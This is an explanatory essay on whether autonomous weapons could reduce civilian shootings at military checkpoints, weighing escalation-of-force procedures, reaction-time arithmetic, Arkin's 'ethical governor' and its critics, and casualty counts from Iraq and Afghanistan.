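# Would autonomous systems reduce fear-driven civilian casualties at checkpoints?

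## How do soldiers at a checkpoint decide whether to shoot?

A military checkpoint is a place on a road where soldiers stop vehicles and pedestrians, usually to search them or keep them out of an area. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents dressed as civilians attacked checkpoints with car bombs, usually driven by suicide attackers. Soldiers had seconds to judge whether an approaching car was a bomb, and they often judged wrongly. American and allied soldiers in both countries shot many civilians they mistook for attackers, both at checkpoints and from convoys and patrols that followed the same rules.

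Some roboticists argue that an armed machine could do better than a soldier because it has no fear for its life and so could wait longer before firing. Whether they are right depends first on what the soldier has to do and how much time he has to do it.

### The post and its variants

In March 2005, US soldiers at a Baghdad roadblock killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence agent, in a car that did not stop. Pentagon investigators later listed what a checkpoint should have, as quoted by Human Rights Watch (2005): an alert line, a warning line and a stop line on the approach, a search area, and an "overwatch" area. At the alert line, the farthest out, soldiers flash lights at the driver. At the warning line they use signals that are harder to mistake, up to warning shots. At the stop line he must halt until soldiers wave him forward to be searched. A gunner in the overwatch area covers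 the soldiers doing the searching and usually decides whether to shoot.

Such a line may be just a lamp post that the gunner has picked out, so a driver can cross it without knowing it exists. Most drivers still respond to the lights. According to the US investigators' account in the Christian Science Monitor's *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting*, soldiers at the Calipari roadblock had turned back 15 to 30 vehicles that evening before the Italian car arrived, and none had gone more than a few metres past the alert line. The gunners first saw the Italian car about 140 metres away and thought it was travelling at more than 50 miles an hour.

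That roadblock had no signs telling drivers to slow down and no rubber speed bumps, though soldiers can easily carry both, as Human Rights Watch pointed out. The shooting might never have happened with such basic warnings, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Baghdad shooting highlights checkpoint shortcomings* (2005). Checkpoints without them are common where soldiers set up in a hurry. The US Army calls a checkpoint that goes up quickly and operates for a short time a "snap" traffic control point, and even a driver who uses the road every day won't have seen it before.

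A convoy has no such lines because it is moving. Many US vehicles in Iraq carried signs telling other motorists to stay back 100 metres. Lieutenant Colonel Randall Bagwell, who had been chief of operational law for the US-led force there, wrote in The Army Lawyer (2008) that the signs were ineffective in some areas and unrealistic in traffic as heavy as Baghdad's. They also addressed only drivers behind the vehicles, not those coming from the front or a side street. If a car and a convoy approach each other head-on, each at 60 km/h, the gap between them closes at 120 km/h.

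Soldiers on a foot patrol have even less time and space to decide. They carry no barriers, and a stranger can step out of a doorway ten metres away. He can cover that distance in about seven seconds at a walk or about two at a run.

### Hostile intent

Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when its members may fire. Under the US standing rules of 2005, soldiers may fire in self-defence at someone who commits a hostile act, meaning an actual attack, or shows hostile intent, meaning "the threat of imminent use of force". *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), a study by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic based on about 50 interviews with soldiers, veterans and other experts, breaks the definition of hostile intent into three elements: a threat must exist; it must be a threat of force against the United States, its troops, or other people or property that the rules cover;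 and the force must be imminent. With a car bomb, the hostile act is the explosion, and waiting for it would be too late. A gunner's decision at a checkpoint therefore depends almost entirely on intent, which he has to infer from the way a car moves.

Under the 2005 rules, an "imminent" attack is not necessarily immediate or instantaneous, which is a looser definition than the ordinary one of "about to happen". At a checkpoint, a car bomb 100 metres away cannot yet kill many people at the post, and the attack is still several seconds away. But if the gunner had to wait until the explosion was an instant away, he would shoot too late to stop the car.

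The clinic objects that the rules set aside the ordinary meaning of "imminent" without replacing it. They set no outer limit in time, so the soldier has to decide for himself what counts. NATO's test is much narrower, "manifest, instant and overwhelming", according to Just Security's *Hostile Intent and Civilian Protection*, a summary of the clinic's findings. How much this difference matters at a checkpoint is less clear than the clinic suggests. The loose wording clearly matters for a man digging beside a road at night, who may be burying a bomb for next week or watering his field. A driver six seconds away is an imminent threat on most readings if he is an attacker, but the gunner doesn't know whether he is.

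The Army Lawyer describes the legal standard as an objective one. A soldier is justified in firing if a reasonable soldier in similar circumstances would have believed that the person was attacking or about to attack, even if the driver turns out to have been harmless. "Similar circumstances" covers the soldier's training and experience and the chaos of a split-second decision.

### Two versions of the five Ss

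Escalation of force is the military's name for the graded steps from warning to lethal fire against someone who approaches. US soldiers learned the steps as "the 5 Ss". Two lists go by that name, and they serve different purposes.

The older list comes from peacekeeping and riot control. In Bagwell's textbook case, a squad stands between two ethnic groups and an angry crowd throws rocks at it. The soldiers have already concluded that the crowd is a threat, and the steps govern how much force they use against it. They first *shout* at the crowd to stop and go home, then *show* their weapons, then *shove* people back or use other non-lethal means. Next they *shoot* a warning shot, and as a last resort they *shoot* at the particular people in the crowd who endanger them. If someone's life is in immediate danger, they may skip the earlier steps.

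At a checkpoint this fails at the start. (Nobody can shove a car, for one thing.) The sequence begins only once the soldier has decided that the driver is hostile, and in Iraq that was the very thing soldiers kept getting wrong. In 2005 the US command there issued new guidance that turned the steps into a test of whether a threat existed. The later list runs as follows:

1. *Shout*: call out, use hand signals, or sound an air horn or loudspeaker.
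2. *Shock*: shine a spotlight or a dazzling laser at the windscreen, to make sure of the driver's attention.
3. *Show*: raise a weapon, load a round and aim, so that he can see what comes next.
4. *Split-second observation*: look again and reconsider whether he is a threat.
5. *Shoot*: fire a warning shot, then a shot to disable the car, then shots to kill.

Warning procedures varied from unit to unit. Graham Phillips, an army sergeant who served in Iraq, told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that his unit pointed lasers at the ground in front of the car, then at the windscreen, then fired a warning shot off to the side, then shot at the engine block and finally at the windscreen. The lasers were usually enough. The first three steps hurt nobody, and most harmless drivers obey them, so a driver who keeps coming is more likely to be a threat.

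The obvious weakness of this test is that people fail it for innocent reasons. The clinic's interviewees had met drivers who did not know how a checkpoint worked, drivers with faulty brakes, and one who was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. Others had the radio on and didn't hear the shots, or were on the phone, drunk, or driving without their glasses. One officer said the driver simply wasn't paying attention "nine times out of ten". That is a recollection, not a count, but several other veterans also said that most of the behaviour that set off the steps proved harmless. An army lawyer explained that if a car keeps speeding, soldiers conclude that "they've seen my shot, they know my rules", and so presume bad intentions. But the driver may not have noticed the shot, may not know the rules, and may mean no harm.

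Bagwell objected instead to how the army taught the new list. According to a training diagram used in Afghanistan, soldiers were supposed to begin the steps when they "observed or perceived" hostile intent, but the steps were meant to help them find out whether someone had hostile intent. A soldier who took the diagram literally would have to believe that nearly every civilian he met was hostile before he could even wave a flag. Bagwell wanted to drop the word "escalation" and call the procedure the Threat Assessment Process. In his version, the soldier can begin at the slightest suspicion. He gets the person's attention, communicates what the person has to do, and decides whether the person is a threat. He can use the measures in any order and doesn't have to wait for one to fail before trying another. If the threat is obvious, he can skip the whole process. By 2015 the US military's *Operational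 Law Handbook* described escalation of force as a "threat assessment process".

Compliance is only one of the clues soldiers use. Bagwell also lists hands kept out of sight, manoeuvring that seems to seek a tactical advantage, sweating and shifty eyes. For cars, the most useful clue may be the number of people inside. Almost all suicide car bombers in Iraq had travelled alone, so passengers, especially children, were good evidence that a car was harmless. Most of these clues are visible only at close range and in decent light, and a gunner looking into headlights at 100 metres can see none of them.

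### How much time there is

A car at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres a second, so it crosses 100 metres in 6 seconds. If the gunner spreads Phillips's five steps evenly over that distance, each gets 1.2 seconds. The driver needs perhaps 1.5 seconds to notice a light, realise it is meant for him and start braking, so the second laser signal comes before he can react to the first. Hard braking on a dry road slows the car by about 7 metres per second every second, so stopping takes another 2.4 seconds. The car stops 3.9 seconds after the first signal, but the shot at the engine block is due at 3.6 seconds. A driver who obeyed the first signal as fast as he could would escape that shot only if the gunner noticed the car slowing.

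The same assumptions give the distance he needs. It is the distance he travels before he reacts plus the distance he travels while braking:

d = vt + v²/2a = (16.7 × 1.5) + (16.7² / 14) ≈ 25 + 20 = 45 metres

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. A warning helps only if it reaches the driver while he is at least 45 metres from the post. That leaves the gunner the first 55 metres, or 3.3 seconds, to notice the car, decide and signal. If the car has to stop 30 metres short of the post, because a bomb kills at a distance, the gunner has 1.5 seconds.

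| Speed of the car | Distance when the gunner first reacts | Time until it reaches the post | Distance the driver needs to stop | Time in which a warning can still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 100 m | 6.0 s | 45 m | 3.3 s |
| 80 km/h | 140 m | 6.3 s | 69 m | 3.2 s |
| 60 km/h | 200 m | 12.0 s | 45 m | 9.3 s |
| 30 km/h | 100 m | 12.0 s | 17 m | 9.9 s |

The second row roughly matches the situation that the gunners at the Calipari roadblock described. The last row shows the effect of slowing cars with a speed bump. Halving the speed doubles the time until the car arrives but triples the time for warnings, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Doubling the distance increases warning time by almost as much. The Army Lawyer puts it as "distance equals time", and soldiers who let a car get too close before they react often feel they must treat it as a threat.

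The gunner has to decide whether to shoot before the six seconds are up, because a car keeps rolling after its engine is disabled or its driver is killed.

### False alarms and misses

A soldier can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is treating a harmless person as an attacker. If he then fires, the result is a wrongful shooting, even if he followed every rule. A miss is failing to treat a real attacker as one; the term does not refer to a shot that misses its target.

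How often a soldier shoots harmless people or fails to shoot attackers depends partly on his discrimination, which is how well he tells them apart, and partly on his firing threshold, which is how probable an attack must seem before he fires. Discrimination and threshold are easy to confuse because a change in either can reduce the number of harmless people he shoots.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars ignore the first signal and ten of them are car bombs, a base rate of 1 per cent. The gunner sorts the cars into three groups by what he can see. Twenty look alarming, and five of those are bombs, a chance of 25 per cent. Eighty look doubtful, and four of those are bombs, a chance of 5 per cent. The other 900 look unremarkable, and one of them is a bomb.

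If a soldier fires whenever the chance of an attack is 5 per cent or more, he shoots at 100 cars. He stops nine bombs and misses one, and 91 of the cars he fires on are harmless. If he raises his threshold to 20 per cent but can see no better than before, he shoots at only the 20 alarming cars. Fifteen of those are harmless, and five bombs get through.

Suppose instead that he keeps the threshold at 5 per cent but can see well enough to count the people in each car. All ten bombers are alone, while 60 of the 91 harmless cars have passengers, so he lets those 60 go.

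| | Cars fired on | Bombs stopped | Harmless cars fired on | Bombs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gunner | 100 | 9 | 91 | 1 |
| Higher threshold, same view | 20 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Same threshold, better view | 40 | 9 | 31 | 1 |

With the higher threshold, the gunner shoots at 15 harmless cars instead of 31, but four more bombs reach the post, where they may kill civilians in the queue as well as soldiers. A claim that a gunner or machine shoots fewer civilians therefore means little without the number of bombs that the same gunner or machine fails to stop.

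When a gunner holds his fire for two more seconds, a car at 60 km/h comes 33 metres closer. The delay improves his discrimination if he uses it to count the people in the car, but if he learns nothing, it only raises his threshold for shooting.

### Two kinds of weapon that take the gunner away

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and fires on targets without further human action. At a checkpoint it would be a gun with sensors and software that tracked each car, gave warnings, assessed whether the driver was hostile and fired, with no human decision between the car's arrival and the shot. People would still decide beforehand where to put it and how high to set its firing threshold. A gun that picks out a car by itself but fires only when a person approves the shot is not autonomous in this sense.

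The operator of a remote-controlled weapon aims and fires it from somewhere else, perhaps a bunker behind the checkpoint or another country. He watches the road through a camera and has to make the same judgement as a gunner at the checkpoint, in the same few seconds. Remote-controlled and autonomous weapons both remove the need for a gunner within reach of a bomb, but they don't protect soldiers who still search cars by hand.

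## Why might a machine without fear do better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case that armed machines could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. He gives six reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), and three of them apply directly to a gunner watching a car approach. A robot that cannot identify a target with confidence does not need to shoot to protect itself. It may also have better sensors than human eyes. Engineers can build it without the fear and anger that cloud a soldier's judgement.

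Arkin also expects robots to combine information from more sources than a person can, to report soldiers who break the rules, and to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit what they see to what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A gunner who expects a car bomb may similarly misread a driver's slow reaction to a light.

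A machine's lack of fear and its lack of a life to lose are separate advantages. A calm soldier can still die if he lets a bomber through, so he has good reason to keep his firing threshold low. Fear may lower it further and may also make him misread what he sees. Remote control also removes the danger to the soldier, so that advantage does not require an autonomous weapon.

Arkin (2015) comes closest to the checkpoint case when he writes that machines could take far more risk than soldiers to assess hostile intent. But in the same article he would limit them to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, and to wars between states rather than counterinsurgencies, so that they meet few civilians. They would work alongside soldiers, and a person could override them. A checkpoint is a narrow mission, but the ones in Iraq and Afghanistan were part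 of counterinsurgencies, and nearly everyone who drove up to them was a civilian. An autonomous gun at such a checkpoint would therefore fall outside the limits Arkin sets.

In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020), Arkin also called for a moratorium on releasing these weapons until someone has shown that they reduce harm to civilians, and for a ban if they cannot do so. Armies have used them without waiting for that evidence. Autonomous drones have killed soldiers and three civilians in Ukraine, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026). The philosopher Robert Sparrow, interviewed in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), doubted that the drone that killed the civilians was fully autonomous.

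### The ethical governor

Arkin calls his proposed software check an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes to fire and the weapon itself, and it works in four steps:

1. The robot's perception software puts the target in a class, such as "combatant", and attaches a number for how certain it is. If the number is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can try to get a better view.
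2. The governor goes through a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the shot.
3. It looks for a rule that positively requires the robot to fire. If there is none, it blocks the shot.
4. It searches the available weapons and aiming points for the combination that would do the least harm to bystanders, and blocks the shot if even that harm is too great for the importance of the target.

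Arkin's laboratory tested a prototype of the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected the cemetery. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a bomb release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, a risk its settings allowed.

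In both scenarios the software was given the fact that the troops and the convoy were enemies, but at a checkpoint nobody knows whether an approaching car is hostile. The governor can hold a robot to a firing threshold, but it doesn't help the robot tell attackers from civilians. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars, even those in the most alarming group each had only a 25 per cent chance of carrying a bomb. A governor with its threshold at 90 per cent would not fire on any of the cars, so no harmless driver would be shot, but all ten bombs would get through.

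Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, called the governor a "back-end system" in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) because it depends entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet built. Arkin doesn't really dispute this, and lists software that can tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

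### What the misconduct figures cover

Arkin argues that human soldiers set a low standard for machines to meet, and his main evidence is a survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq that the Army Surgeon General's office published in November 2006. As Arkin reports it, about 10 per cent admitted mistreating noncombatants. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the two groups together thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. About 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

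These figures are troubling, but they measure mistreatment, defined as hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, without need. They would not cover a gunner who kills a family because he honestly mistakes their car for a bomb. The findings Arkin quotes deal with anger, attitudes, combat experience and loyalty to comrades, and none of them measures fear or counts shootings. The 17 per cent figure may matter, since a soldier who thinks every civilian is an insurgent will easily see hostile intent.

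Arkin's argument about fear relies on a line from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote that fear and hysteria are "always latent in combat" and push soldiers towards crimes. In 2020, Arkin listed carelessness, atrocities, anger and frustration as the causes of civilian casualties, but not fear.

### Four premises

For an autonomous weapon to reduce fear-driven deaths at checkpoints, four things have to be true:

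1. Fear causes a substantial share of the deaths.
2. A machine can afford to wait.
3. It discriminates at least as well as a soldier.
4. The people who deploy it will set it to wait.

Investigators' records would support the claim that fear causes wrongful shootings if they showed gunners who had the time and the view to recognise a harmless car and fired anyway. They would count against it if most of the dead had driven past lines they could not see, so that a calm person following the same orders would have fired too. Experimenters can also frighten some people, leave others calm and compare how often each group shoots. The share of wrongful shootings caused by fear limits how many a machine could prevent by being fearless. If fear causes 30 of every 100 wrongful shootings by soldiers, a machine that avoids all 30 but fires wrongly 50 per cent more often for every other reason would raise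 the remaining 70 to 105, which is more than the soldiers' total.

A robot can wait longer before firing only if people are far enough away from it. In the earlier calculation for a car at 60 km/h, a robot standing alone gains 1.8 seconds for warnings, because the car no longer has to stop 30 metres short of the post. It gains no time if it is beside soldiers searching cars or families waiting in a queue. Plans of real posts would show how often a robot could be placed far enough from everyone else, and recordings of real approaches would show whether drivers reveal their intentions in those 1.8 seconds.

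To test how well the machine tells attackers from harmless people, someone would have to show soldiers and the machine the same recorded approaches, set the machine to miss as many attackers as the soldiers did, and count the harmless people each fired on. A fair test would also give the machine the extra seconds it has to decide, so it could be slightly worse than a soldier at any given moment and still do better overall. If it fired on more harmless people than the soldiers did even then, the premise would be false.

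Arkin says in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that the machine should outperform soldiers in following the laws of war "without mission performance erosion". Stopping car bombs is a large part of a checkpoint's mission, so a machine that spared drivers only by letting more bombs through would not meet his standard.

The last premise is about how commanders would act. Arkin says that a commander could sacrifice a robot without reservation, but a commander may have reservations if his own soldiers are behind it. The robot may also be expensive. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry gun that can detect people and fire when a person gives the command, cost $200,000 apiece, according to Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012). The best evidence would be the firing thresholds that armies have chosen for such guns, and whether they lowered them after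 an attack.

Sharkey makes fun of the idea of an "ethical" robot by comparing it to a thermostat. In his example, the owner of a care home turns the heating down to save money, and his residents get hypothermia. The law then forces him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because people made the moral decision when they had it installed. A robot's patience is likewise a setting that people choose and can change.

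### Discrimination and intentions

Sharkey's main objection is that robots lack what they would need to tell civilians from combatants: good enough sensors and vision software, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could put into code, and common sense about what is going on around them.

The objection about sensors is the most outdated. Sharkey thought in 2012 that limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years, and armies now have sensors that detect far more than a soldier can see. The missing definition matters less at a checkpoint than elsewhere, because the gunner has to predict what a driver will do, and a legal definition wouldn't help him much with that. The objection about common sense remains. Software that tracks only speed and distance will not realise, as a soldier might, that a driver hasn't slowed down because the sun is in his eyes.

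Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also argue in their 2012 report that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding why the person is acting that way, which a soldier can do and a robot cannot. In their example, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and shouts at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise her fear and see that nobody means any harm.

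The example works for a foot patrol, where the soldier can see her face. It works much less well for a distant car at night, and a badly frightened gunner may be unable to imagine how the driver feels. So the human advantage is probably greatest at close range in daylight, and a machine has the best chance of outperforming soldiers where they can see least.

Arkin mostly replies that his critics have not shown such a machine to be impossible. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier, and points out that people have built supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars, but he adds that success will come "not soon and not easily". Sharkey admits that he cannot rule out a breakthrough. They agreed fairly closely about the machines of their day but differed over what to do in the meantime. Arkin wanted to pause deployment and continue the research, while Sharkey wanted a ban.

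Arkin also accuses Human Rights Watch of inconsistency. The group had urged armies to use precision-guided bombs in cities because they kill fewer civilians, and he argues that an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians would deserve the same support. The comparison is fair as far as the number of deaths goes. But a guided bomb more accurately hits a target that a person has chosen, while an autonomous gun chooses whom to shoot, which is the decision gunners at checkpoints got wrong.

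### Emotion as a restraint

A machine without fear would also lack pity. In response to the argument from fear and anger, Human Rights Watch says that emotions don't always lead to irrational killing, and that a person who identifies with someone else will be more reluctant to harm him. Some support for this comes from a study Arkin cites of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War. About 80 per cent had had the chance to fire at enemy positions during an engagement, but only 15 per cent had done so. Historians have since questioned the figure, and Arkin takes it as a sign of poor fighting spirit. But if it is even roughly right, many soldiers have a reluctance to kill that a machine would have only if someone programmed it in.

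*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons, adds that some of the worst violence in modern history was systematic, citing colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Those were deliberate policies, unlike a gunner's mistake. The closest parallel at a checkpoint would be a firing threshold that is set too low and copied to every gun in the country. A nervous soldier endangers the drivers on only one road, and the soldier at the next post may be calmer.

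Arkin generally argues that human biology works against the laws of war, though Sharkey quotes him as writing that for a machine to be truly ethical "emotions may be required". Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues similarly and objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. That objection is sound for checkpoints, where the person a machine would replace is tired, possibly frightened and has about three seconds to act. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, holds that giving a machine a role that used to rest on human judgement needs moral scrutiny even if the machine doesn't "decide" anything as a person would.

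### Sparrow's objection from respect

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, accepts more of Arkin's case than most critics do. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he grants that autonomous weapons might be more reliable than people against tanks, ships or aircraft in a confined area, but he does not expect them to be more reliable in cities for the foreseeable future.

He also doubts that a machine could call for human help whenever it met a case it couldn't resolve. He argues that knowing when it needed help would take as much understanding as solving the problem. This seems too strong, because software might correctly estimate that cars of a certain kind have a 5 per cent chance of being bombs without being able to tell which ones are, and that would be enough for it to call for help. But in practice, the person who answered would have only a few seconds to take in the scene.

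Sparrow then argues that doing better than human beings is not good enough, because soldiers who kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves by saying that others kill three. He says we can reasonably expect perfect compliance from people, even if they seldom achieve it, because they are free to comply. But he is talking about deliberate and negligent killing. A gunner who is careful and follows every rule can still misjudge a car, and can be certain of never shooting a harmless driver only by never shooting at all.

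He is also unpersuaded by the reply that civilians might prefer the machine. He writes that they may face a choice between autonomous weapons and "poorly trained and often terrified human beings". Picking the weapons may be rational, but people who must accept one danger or the other have hardly consented.

Sparrow's deeper objection would stand even if all four premises were true. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, a person who attacks someone must treat him as a human being and not just as part of a situation. If a machine selects the target, it seems that nobody has related to the person who dies in that way. But Sparrow acknowledges that an officer who launches a cruise missile doesn't know whom it will kill either, and that one could treat the robot as the officer's tool in the same way. He therefore appeals to convention. He argues that what counts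 as respect depends partly on what people generally think, as with the treatment of corpses, and that most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for his life. He concedes that this makes the case weaker than critics would like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

The argument from respect is not about how many drivers would die. Someone who accepts it has to be willing to keep soldiers at the gun even if a machine would shoot fewer people, and a driver with his children in the back may not feel that this choice respects him.

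Sparrow had also argued that it may be impossible to hold anyone fairly responsible for what such a weapon does. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) answered with a prototype of software that advises on responsibility before a mission begins. The ethical governor also permits no shot unless a person has assumed responsibility. This would establish whom to blame without giving that person any control over the particular shot.

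### A machine that advises

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he describes a day in August 2009 when his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

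He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision. In his view, autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. He thinks computers lack the judgement needed for close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

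Ramos's story supports his conclusion, that a human should have the last word, less well than he suggests. It happened in a firefight, not at a checkpoint, and he hit his own men. By his account, fear did not cause the mistake. All his information pointed the same way and was wrong, which is close to the danger that Arkin calls scenario fulfilment. The incident is good evidence that an experienced leader with every advantage can misidentify people, and that a second opinion would have been worth having. Ramos has to rely on his general argument about judgement to show that the last word should be a human's.

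Arkin also suggested, in 2015, ethical advisory systems for soldiers as another way to protect civilians. Either man's system would face the problem of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when they should doubt it. Human Rights Watch cites the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its operators have about half a second to overrule it, and few are willing to. A gunner at a checkpoint would have a little longer, but he would need courage to hold his fire after a car bomb warning.

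## How many civilians were shot, and how many people shot were attackers?

The number of lives a more patient gunner could save depends on how many harmless people soldiers shoot and how many of the people they shoot are attackers. Nobody knows either number exactly. The US military counted these shootings only for certain periods, and much of the public record comes from leaks.

### The military's own counts in Iraq

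No checkpoint count exists for the first months after the invasion. Human Rights Watch's *Hearts and Minds* estimated that US forces killed 94 civilians in questionable circumstances in Baghdad between May and September 2003. That figure includes deaths away from checkpoints, and the group had confirmed only 20 of the deaths itself.

Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a Pentagon office that draws lessons from past operations, puts the number of civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2005 at more than 500 (*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, 2013). A military briefing paper reported by Reuters (Macdonald, 2006) gave an average of seven Iraqi civilians killed each week in 2005, or about 350 over the year. The two figures are consistent if soldiers wounded about two people for each one they killed. But a military spokeswoman told Reuters that commanders had begun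 tracking the incidents only in July 2005, so the figures for the first half of the year were probably reconstructed afterwards.

In early 2006, headquarters staff in Baghdad spent eight weeks compiling every escalation-of-force incident in the country. According to the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, there were more than 600, of which about 5 per cent ended in a civilian's death and 11 per cent in an injury, which works out to more than 30 deaths and more than 60 injuries. The count includes incidents in which soldiers signalled to a driver but never fired.

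More than 70 per cent of those incidents happened in daytime. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine would help most at night, but it isn't conclusive, because the newspaper doesn't report what share of the deaths happened after dark.

Thirty deaths in eight weeks is just under four a week, which matches the Reuters briefing paper's rate for January 2006. The rate had fallen to one a week by June, according to the same paper. *Rights Groups Urge US to Release Statistics on Iraqi Casualties* (2006) reported that Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-ranking US commander in Iraq, offered no detailed breakdown to support the claim.

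Al Jazeera later checked Chiarelli's claim against leaked military reports, in an analysis republished by IslamWeb as *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths* (2010). It found 73 civilian deaths in the five months before he spoke, about 3.5 a week, and concluded that he had understated the killing. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a five-month average against the rate at the end of the period. Still, a steady fall from four deaths a week to one would have produced only about 54 deaths, so either most of the fall came late or the military had missed some deaths.

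The next official figure is 429 civilians killed or wounded in the year to mid-2007. It comes from a briefing for General David Petraeus, then the top commander in Iraq. Nancy Youssef of McClatchy Newspapers obtained the figures, and *US shot or killed 429 Iraqi civilians in the last year* (2007) quotes her report at length. The figures cover 3,200 incidents in which soldiers fired warning shots, and leave out civilians who died in raids, arrests and battles. In the leaked reports for the same year, Al Jazeera counted 567 dead and wounded, about a third more.

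### The war logs

Soldiers wrote the leaked reports, known as the Iraq war logs, between 2004 and 2009. There are nearly 400,000 of them, each recording an event that the soldiers' unit considered significant. The website WikiLeaks obtained the logs and shared them with several news organisations, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Iraq war logs* (2010) describes. The Bureau then went through the checkpoint and convoy reports by hand.

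Truthout's *Iraq* reports 13,963 incidents and 832 deaths. Of the dead, 681 were civilians, 120 were insurgents, and the other 31 were apparently Iraqi soldiers and police. Channel 4 News' *Iraq war files* (2010), which draws on the same database, reports 834 deaths but also 681 civilians. Al Jazeera rounds the civilian deaths to 680.

With or without the two extra deaths, civilians were about 82 per cent of the dead and insurgents about 14 per cent. Channel 4 News also says that civilians outnumbered insurgents by four to one, but 681 to 120 is nearly six to one. The broadcaster may have compared civilians with everyone else who died, including the Iraqi soldiers and police.

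The logs also record 2,218 wounded civilians. Al Jazeera counted more than 300 civilians injured by warning shots that ricocheted, though it adds that soldiers may sometimes have called a badly aimed shot a ricochet. If those people are among the 2,218, they make up about one in seven. Some were bystanders whom no gunner had mistaken for attackers. Better judgement about drivers would have spared these bystanders only if it had led to fewer warning shots.

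Recorded civilian deaths rose from 22 in 2004 to nearly 300 in 2005. Part of the rise may be due to better reporting, because commanders started tracking incidents in mid-2005, though Truthout takes it to mean that the shootings got worse. The 2005 count is still below the military's own figure of about 350 for that year. For the year to mid-2007, however, the logs contain more casualties than the briefing. So neither record is complete, and adding the counts together would be wrong because their periods overlap.

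| Period | Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2005 | Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis | Escalation-of-force incidents | Over 500 civilians killed or wounded |
| All of 2005 | Macdonald | Escalation-of-force incidents | About 350 civilians killed |
| Eight weeks in early 2006 | Stars and Stripes | The same, including incidents without shots | Over 600 incidents, over 30 deaths, over 60 injuries |
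| Year to mid-2007 | *US shot or killed 429 Iraqi civilians in the last year* | Incidents with warning shots | 3,200 incidents, 429 civilians killed or wounded |
| 2004–2009 | Truthout | Leaked reports on checkpoints and convoys | 13,963 incidents, 832 deaths, of which 681 civilians and 120 insurgents |

### Afghanistan

Reliable numbers for Afghanistan begin only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis. Its total for Iraq in the first half of 2005 was eight times its highest total for Afghanistan in any similar period. The study attributes such differences to factors including traffic, roads and the location of troops.

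*Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) cited military statistics showing that American and NATO troops killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 in 95 convoy and checkpoint shootings between the summer of 2009 and March 2010. Military officials said that none of the victims had proved to be a danger. Six weeks later, *Shootings of Afghans on Rise at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reported 28 killed and 43 wounded since the start of 2010, a period that overlaps the first. Commanders still knew of no one killed or wounded who had carried a weapon that endangered the troops.

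McClatchy Newspapers' *Airstrikes kill fewer Afghans, but more dying on ground* reported 113 Afghans killed in such incidents in 2009, while the United Nations counted 36. The article gives the 113 alongside a combined total for deaths and injuries, so it probably includes the wounded. That would put it close to Oppel's count of 110 dead and wounded, which covers a partly different period.

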